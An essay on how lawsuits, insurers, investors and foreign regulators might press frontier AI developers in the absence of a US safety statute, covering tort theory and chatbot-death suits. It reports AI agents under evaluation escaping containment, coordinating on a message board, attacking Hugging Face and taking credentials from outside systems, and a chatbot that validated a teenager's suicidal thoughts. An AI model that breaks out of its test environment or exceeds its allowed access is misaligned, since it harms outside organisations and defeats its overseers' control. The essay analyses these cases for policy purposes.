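# Litigation, insurers, investors and foreign regulators as substitute sources of pressure on AI developers

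## What legislation does, and what would have to replace it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of what could keep their models from causing very large harms happens inside the companies, where staff test models for dangerous capabilities, contain them during those tests, guard their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), report incidents, and sometimes delay or withhold a release. Legislators can make these catastrophic-risk practices compulsory, but the United States Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

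Without a safety statute, other parties can still press AI developers to be careful. Injured people and state attorneys general can sue, insurers can refuse cover or attach conditions to it, investors can demand information about risks, and foreign governments can set terms for entry to their markets. How far these parties can replace a safety statute depends on what such a statute does.

### The functions of a safety statute

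A safety statute sets duties before harm occurs, gives officials a right to information, holds competitors to the same rules, and punishes violations. Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. The bill would do all of this, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how.

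The bill would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that covers how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developer would have these duties whether or not anything had gone wrong.

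Officials would have several ways to learn what happens inside the companies. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and large ones would undergo an independent audit every year. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also retain a licensed outside verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

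Uniformity matters because a company that holds a model back for two more months of testing loses ground to a rival that does not. A common rule removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers. The bill provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, bring criminal charges.

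The statutes passed so far impose limited obligations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes by the Washington research institute CSIS, found the same four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. California's governor vetoed a more demanding 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined revived that requirement. So for now, the fair comparison for a lawsuit or an insurance policy is a modest disclosure law.

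Even a modest law gives a company's promises legal weight. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's current safety law, S.B. 53. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that the company's own framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Without the statute, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation rather than a possible legal violation. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company wrote the ambiguous text that its critics want the state to enforce.

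### What counts as a substitute

A substitute pressure is any pressure on developers that does not depend on new legislation in their own country. California's S.B. 53 does not count because it is new legislation, even though a state passed it instead of Congress. A state attorney general who sues an AI company under a decades-old consumer-protection law exerts a substitute pressure. So does the European Union when it applies its AI Act to American companies, which it can fine or cut off from the European market. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, was gaining 38 staff at the end of July 2026.

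Voluntary pledges fall outside the definition for a different reason. A substitute pressure requires an outside party who can impose consequences whether or not the company agrees, and a pledge gives nobody that power. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which overlap heavily with what the state laws now require. A signatory that stops keeping these commitments faces embarrassment, but the commitments themselves give nobody the power to penalize it. CSIS attributes the lightness of such industry schemes to the companies' preference for flexibility and for making their own decisions. Pledges can still add to outside pressure, because an investor or a plaintiff may point to a published promise and ask why the company broke it.

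### Where American lawmaking stands

The Trump administration came to office opposed to binding AI rules, including state rules. Its December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined how the government might limit federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so either the task force has to persuade a judge to block it, or Congress has to pass a federal law that displaces it, which is called pre-emption.

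Three states have legislated regardless. California's S.B. 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois's governor signed a third law in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Lawmakers say the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the Illinois signing.

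Opinions differ on how much these laws achieve. S.B. 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That fine is small for a company that spends billions on a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also favors light regulation, but notes that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. He expects problems in Illinois too, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors and the law doesn't explicitly let the state write detailed rules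 for them.

Proposals in Congress have grown more serious over the year. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed safety frameworks on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and, for three years, pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Safety groups objected immediately, and a leader of one called the pre-emption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and narrows the pre-emption to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It was still in committee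 in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026).

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cited President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

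On September 29, companies joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The outside audits are a real addition and come before those in Illinois, but no statute enforces the deadline.

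The 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The phrase "legislative retreat" described 2025 much better than it describes late 2026. In 2025, Congress debated and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have put nothing in their place. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more widely willing to regulate, and the leading bills now combine pre-emption of state laws with federal duties.

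The executive branch has not consistently held back either. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, could find software vulnerabilities on a scale that alarmed officials. The administration considered requiring review before release but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Ten days later it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from a related Anthropic model, Fable 5. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The government could evidently stop a release without a safety statute, but it did so with powers that Congress had written for other purposes and without due process for the company. As of December 2026, the will to legislate exists, but it is unclear how long a law will take. Substitute pressures matter most during that delay and for whatever the eventual law leaves out.

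### Durability and safety relevance

Durability is how well a pressure withstands political opposition, unfavorable markets and the developer's own tactics. It depends on who can end the pressure, how quickly they could do so, and whether the developer can avoid it in the meantime, for instance by settling a case quietly, changing insurer or keeping a product out of a country.

Safety relevance is the extent to which a company's cheapest way to relieve a pressure is to improve its catastrophic-risk practices. A large penalty does not by itself make a pressure safety-relevant. For example, a ruinous fine for failing to label AI-generated images would lead companies to label them, but it would not change how they contain models under test.

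California's S.B. 53 is a useful test case, although it is a statute and not a substitute. Congress could end it with a single act, and both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act target it. Unless Congress does, a developer would find it hard to escape the law by leaving California. But a developer can get by with a thin document, as xAI has, so the easiest response is to publish something general. The law improves safety only where a company's written commitments are specific enough for someone to catch it breaking them. Overall, the law is fairly hard to escape, easy for Congress to remove, and moderate in its effect on practice.

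Stronger laws do not necessarily do better on relevance. Bullock noted that under the June draft a developer could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or for denying access to records, but the draft did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. A company seeking the cheapest response would then hire the auditor and grant access to its records without improving its precautions.

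### Three test cases

Three cases of very different size help to show where each pressure works.

In one kind of case, a person in distress talks to a chatbot for weeks and then dies, and the family blames the company. The harm is terrible but small relative to the developer's resources, and the victim is identifiable and has relatives who can sue. The obvious remedies, such as age checks, referrals to crisis lines and limits on certain conversations, concern how the product treats vulnerable people. A developer could adopt all of them without changing how it tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

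Another is an AI agent under test that breaks into an outside company. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the investigations that followed. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the events of July 7 to 13, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between July 11 and 13.

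Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and on July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' role, and it publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

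That admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding six, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The company attributes the incidents mainly to a misconfiguration that left its tests connected to the internet, and stresses that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not broken out of a sealed environment.

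The damage was far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. But containment did not hold and monitoring did not raise the alarm in time, and both are catastrophic-risk practices in the strict sense. The episode also shows why the right to information matters, since a victim that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot sue, claim on its insurance or complain to a regulator. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions only because the company chose to look and then to tell them. Hugging Face did know about its break-in, and California has since sued OpenAI over it.

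The last case is a mass-casualty event that costs more than the developer is worth. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that causes $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could raise only $100 billion by selling everything it owns. Nine-tenths of the bill would go unpaid. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and a cost it will never pay gives it no reason to be careful beforehand. Nobody has suffered this harm yet, so there is no victim to sue and no record of past losses for an insurer to price from. To help, pressure has to reach the developer while the model is still in testing.

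## How the threat of damages is meant to make developers careful

Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying them gives managers a reason to prevent accidents. Tort law determines when an injured person can recover losses from whoever caused them. American judges developed most of this law case by case, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute.

### Negligence and strict liability

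Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court expects of a reasonable company in its position, a level lawyers call the standard of care. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as an exception, mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives another example of strict liability, in which a pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand and its owner must pay regardless of the care taken. Weil wants to extend strict liability to frontier AI developers.

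In negligence cases, courts must decide how much care is enough, and a famous answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the mooring lines of a group of barges, and six soon broke loose. One, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller, leaked and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

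In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this "Hand formula", a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than P multiplied by L. Keeping someone aboard during working hours was a small burden given the danger in a crowded wartime harbour, so the court left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

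The same reasoning works for an AI company. Suppose a developer wants to test how well its agents can hack, and an agent that escaped would do $200 million of damage to outside companies. The developer can choose among three levels of containment:

| Spending on containment | Chance of an escape | Expected harm to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $10 million | $10 million |
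| $3 million | 1% | $2 million | $5 million |
| $8 million | 0.5% | $1 million | $9 million |

The first $3 million lowers the expected harm by $8 million, so a developer that doesn't spend it is negligent. Another $5 million would lower the expected harm by only $1 million more, and a court that followed Hand would not require it. (P here is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of an accident.)

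Either rule should lead a well-informed developer to spend the $3 million. Under strict liability, it bears the total cost in the last column, so it picks the level of spending that makes that total lowest. Under negligence, it owes nothing once it has spent $3 million, even if an agent escapes.

The rules also affect whether the developer runs the test at all. If the test is worth $4 million to the company, it would go ahead under negligence, because its own cost is $3 million. Under strict liability it would cancel the test, because it would also have to pay for the expected harm to others, which raises the cost to $5 million. Shavell shows that, in general, negligence can control how carefully people carry out a dangerous activity but leaves them doing too much of it.

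Negligence law could have a serious gap for frontier AI. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current law "don't build the model" does not count. If nobody yet knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, the plaintiff may have no such step to identify. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, still defends negligence, with qualifications, as the law's most general and flexible tool for governing how companies develop and release frontier models.

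Courts seldom have good figures for the probability of harm (P) or the size of the loss (L). *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply them, as evidence plaintiffs can demand before trial. A developer's own dangerous-capability tests might do the same. That would help plaintiffs, but it would also give a cautious legal department a reason to discourage staff from writing estimates down.

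### The premises of deterrence

The threat of damages can deter a developer only when four conditions hold, any of which can fail: money can compensate for the harm, the victim can trace the harm to the developer, the developer can pay, and its managers foresee the cost before they act.

Courts tend to base damages for a death on the victim's lost future earnings, which Shavell notes can produce low sums for children and the elderly. A developer could then pay every judgment over a teenager's death in full and still have too little reason to prevent the next one. Money cannot make up for a death, but a defender of liability could argue that damages still deter if the company has to pay enough. Shavell's solution is a fine paid to the state on top of the damages. Somebody would have to enact that fine, and until then the size of the deterrent depends on how judges and juries value a life.

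Harms from AI look easier to trace than harms from pollution. Weil expects many of them to lead back to a specific system and the company that trained it, whereas nobody can say whose greenhouse gases caused a particular flood. But knowing which model was involved does not prove that its maker was at fault. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) asks how anyone could prove a defect in a neural network made of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still need to know that an AI had caused the damage. The same article opposes applying strict liability to every AI harm.

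Even a successful plaintiff may collect only part of the loss if someone else shares the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, tests how people respond to rules for dividing fault. Under one of these rules, a party with at least 51% of the fault can be made to cover everyone's share, while a party with less owes only its own. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and the person who misused the AI has no money. If the company that deployed the AI bears 30% of the fault, it owes $30,000, and the victim never recovers the rest. If it bears 60%, it owes the full $100,000. In a pathogen attack, jurors would probably assign most of the fault to the attacker, who couldn't pay. A developer that made the attack possible could therefore owe only a minority of the damages under such a rule, even if it could afford more.

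Besides ability to pay, deterrence depends on managers foreseeing the harm they could be liable for. They may underrate the danger or expect no smaller accidents before a large one. Courts can do little to announce their rules in advance, since they decide cases as they arrive. If AI capabilities advanced very suddenly, the early cases might still be on appeal when the dangerous models were already running. Weil accepts this and would have legislatures settle the rules beforehand. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious party has to approve the risk. Without these measures, managers can still learn from suits against competitors, which alert them to possible damages well before any verdict.

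### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying at any price below that. But a developer worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. It would therefore turn down a $2 billion precaution that would spare society $10 billion in expected harm.

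*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a formal model to analyse how a company behaves when it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. One example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on making it safe.

Negligence works better here than strict liability does. Suppose the $1 trillion developer could halve the risk for $600 million, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's $1 billion expected liability by only $500 million, so the developer would refuse to take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the developer from liability altogether and save it the full $1 billion, so it would agree. Shavell attributes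 the difference to this sharp drop in liability once a company meets the standard of care.

Negligence's advantage has limits. If halving the risk cost $3 billion, the precaution would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer would refuse it under either rule. Negligence also helps only if a court can work out what the right precaution was. For frontier AI, then, strict liability is better at discouraging projects that are too dangerous to attempt, but negligence may do more to make a company careful when it could not pay for the worst outcome.

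The threat of damages weakens when an accident would cost more than the developer could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier companies could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. The richest developers could pay that amount themselves. Because $20 billion is well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, the threat of damages can still work for some events that lawmakers would call catastrophic. A small developer would reach its limit much sooner, and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

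Holding several companies liable for the same harm makes somewhat more money available for compensation, but Weil estimates that it would raise the largest compensable loss by less than a factor of ten. Shavell considers other remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets for anyone who undertakes the activity, liability for parent companies, and criminal penalties for people who have more to fear from prison than from bankruptcy. His later survey adds a tax equal to the expected harm. The $1 trillion developer could never pay a $10 trillion judgment, but it could pay a $10 billion tax in advance. To set that tax, however, an official would have to know that the chance of disaster was 0.1%.

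Even a developer with unlimited wealth would pay no damages for causing human extinction, because there would be no plaintiff to sue and no court to hear the case. The managers would die too, which gives them a reason for caution, but tort law adds nothing to it. The developer would also pay nothing after a disaster that left survivors without functioning courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, developers would not have to pay for most of the expected harm even if the legal system fully compensated every other victim.

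### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) that the choice between relying on lawsuits and setting safety rules in advance depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

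One reason to use liability for frontier AI is that developers understand their models better than officials do, and the threat of damages lets developers choose their own precautions. But OpenAI's delay in discovering its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack showed that developers' advantage in knowledge is smaller than one might expect. Independent audits and mandatory incident reports would also give officials some of the knowledge they lack.

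A developer may be unable to pay the full damages from the mass-casualty event, which is a reason to prefer regulation over liability in that case. A large developer could probably pay in the other two test cases, so ability to pay gives little reason to prefer regulation there.

The break-in is harder to deal with than its modest size suggests, because those responsible may escape suit. Shavell's later survey suggests that the state may be the better enforcer when victims do not know that anyone is harming them, as with odourless, invisible carcinogens. An intrusion that the victim never detects is similar. By contrast, a family that finds months of chatbot conversations on a dead relative's phone probably knows whom to sue.

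Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must also inspect companies that never cause one. The saving is modest for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and supervising them would cost little compared with what they spend on training.

Shavell's framework thus supports leaving much of the chatbot problem to the courts and setting rules in advance for mass-casualty risks. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumed that regulators misjudge risks and that some companies avoid suit or cannot pay damages. In that model, neither liability nor regulation alone gave the right level of safety, and using both was generally better.

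Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should lead because it directly addresses the core problem of developers imposing risks on other people. For the largest risks, Shavell's conditions favour the gap-filler view, though regulation currently leaves a very wide gap for tort law to fill.

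### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of harms that no one could ever pay for, and do so early, when a smaller accident reveals the risk. The developer would compensate the victim of that accident and also pay punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish and discourage especially bad conduct. Their size would reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

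Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, begins the calculation with N, the expected uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have estimated given what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. Juries would hear expert testimony and choose a figure within the reasonable range.

The $1 trillion developer ignored $9 billion of expected harm because it could never pay for it. Suppose, to simplify, that its careless testing also has a 10% chance of causing a break-in at an outside company. If a court charged an extra $90 billion after such a break-in, the developer's expected bill would rise by 10% of $90 billion, or $9 billion, which is the amount it had ignored. It would then have a reason to test more carefully, even though no catastrophe had occurred.

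Judges would hesitate to award damages on this scale. If the break-in did $5 million of damage, the extra award would be 18,000 times the victim's loss. That would invite a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has read the guarantee of due process as a limit on disproportionate punitive damages. Weil acknowledges two more obstacles in existing law. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, so ordinary carelessness is not enough, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He also sees no way for judges to relax these requirements for AI alone, so the change would affect the rest of tort law.

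Estimating N would be hard even if the law allowed it, because experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one witness put it at 0.1% and another at 0.0001%, their figures for the award would differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct number. A jury may be able to tolerate that, but a developer deciding how much to spend on containment needs some idea of what a mistake would cost.

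The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before a disaster. In a discussion of his summary, Weil conceded that it would not work very well if developers expected such warnings to be rare. If a model behaved perfectly until it caused a disaster, courts would never have a chance to make its developer pay for the risk.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. For instance, a company could train its agents not to attempt the clumsy break-ins that victims notice, but leave the more dangerous behaviour untouched. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his formula would apply punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That is very close to a legal test for safety relevance. A chatbot company that could have prevented a death with age checks would pay little or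 nothing extra, while a company that could have prevented a break-in with better containment might pay a great deal. A court would still have to decide which precautions reduce both risks, and researchers do not agree on that either.

Weil has kept to the general plan. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he was due to give in February 2026, the plan combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Other scholars have questioned how far strict liability should go.

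Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to the cost of broad strict liability, which would make companies insure against injuries that many people are already insured against. If customers ultimately pay for this second layer of cover, they could end up worse off even though the products had become safer. The objection is strongest for common, moderate injuries and weaker for a catastrophe that nobody's existing policy could cover.

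Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide liability case by case, according to what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advisers because market losses hit everyone at once, are uninsurable, and lie outside the adviser's control. Catastrophic AI risk is also hard to insure, but the developer can reduce it. The difficulty of insurance therefore counts against strict liability while the developer's control counts in favour, and the answer depends on whether liability is mainly supposed to spread losses or prevent them. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different legal approaches for different AI harms, and expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable.

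Judges could adopt part of Weil's plan without new legislation. Strict liability already covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when done with care, and a court could decide that training certain AI models is one of them. It would first have to accept that the danger is real, which is much of what the wider debate over AI is about. Weil considers legislation the more likely route for punitive damages, the part of his plan designed for the worst risks. That part was supposed to make up for lawmakers' inaction, but it would then depend on them to pass it. If a state did so, Congress could pre-empt the law.

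## Suits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Since October 2024, families have sued AI developers under ordinary tort law over suicides, killings and mental breakdowns that followed long conversations with chatbots. By early December 2026 these suits had led to a few preliminary rulings and a round of settlements, but apparently no verdict.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the suits combine claims of negligence and product liability, the branch of tort law that makes manufacturers pay when their defective products injure people. The plaintiff has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused the harm. A negligence claim also requires showing that the developer owed the injured person a duty of care.

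Whether a chatbot counts as a product is uncertain, because product liability law developed around physical goods. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mushroom guide whose readers became gravely ill, because their complaint was about the book's ideas rather than its paper and binding. Developers want judges to treat chatbot replies the same way. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes how courts avoid this problem by asking whether a particular feature, such as a default, warning or safeguard, resembles something product law already covers. A plaintiff can then sue over a missing safeguard without proving that all software is a product.

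Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, invoke both tests in their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). They argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a teenager's confidant and then give him information about suicide methods. They also say OpenAI had a safer design available, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. The comparison helps their case but is inexact, because recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than telling whether a question about a fictional character is really about the person asking.

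Manufacturers must also warn of dangers they knew or could have known about. The Raines say a warning about emotional dependency would have let them monitor or prevent their son's use of ChatGPT.

California's Supreme Court has ruled that a drug company's duty of care does not require it to speed up the release of a drug that may be safer than the ones it already sells, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. An AI company might cite that decision if it were sued for keeping an old model on sale while developing a safer one. The article cautions that the ruling does not give drug companies blanket immunity for early development decisions.

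Causation is often the hardest thing to prove after a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. The Raines say that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor" in their son's death, a standard that allows for other causes.

### Free speech and Section 230

Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming romantically attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

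Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding such motions, so Garcia still had to prove hers.

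In January 2026, ten months before the scheduled trial, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The evidence therefore never reached a jury, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The law remains a strong defence when outsiders supply the harmful material. A California judge used it to dismiss a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite the scam apps in it, although the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). A chatbot's reply comes from the developer's own model, so Section 230 is a much less natural defence. A developer could still try to argue that the user's prompts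 were the real source of the harmful text.

### Misuse and causation in the Raine case

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. They allege that GPT-4o, the model their son used, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or notified his parents. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its suicide safeguards. Proving this would strengthen their claim for punitive damages.

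OpenAI denied causing the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it. OpenAI also said that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, had bypassed warnings by presenting his questions as fiction, and had broken its terms of use.

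These answers weaken the Raines' case but don't defeat it. A jury could accept that Adam was already at risk and still find that ChatGPT made his death more likely. Under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is fairly easy to foresee that a teenager might pretend to be writing a story. The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that its safeguards worked, but they also suggest that its system detected the danger many times without ending the conversations.

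The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their common questions. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in another case opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred motions about the disclosure of evidence until a coordinating judge took over. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coverage of the coordinated cases gives no trial date.

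Grouping the lawsuits saves each family from having to prove the same facts about GPT-4o separately, but it gives OpenAI more time before a jury hears any of the cases. OpenAI also asked the Raines for footage of their son's memorial services and a list of attendees, and such requests may deter other grieving relatives from suing.

### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concern people who were not using the chatbot. One plaintiff, the widow of a man who died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Another, a survivor named Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

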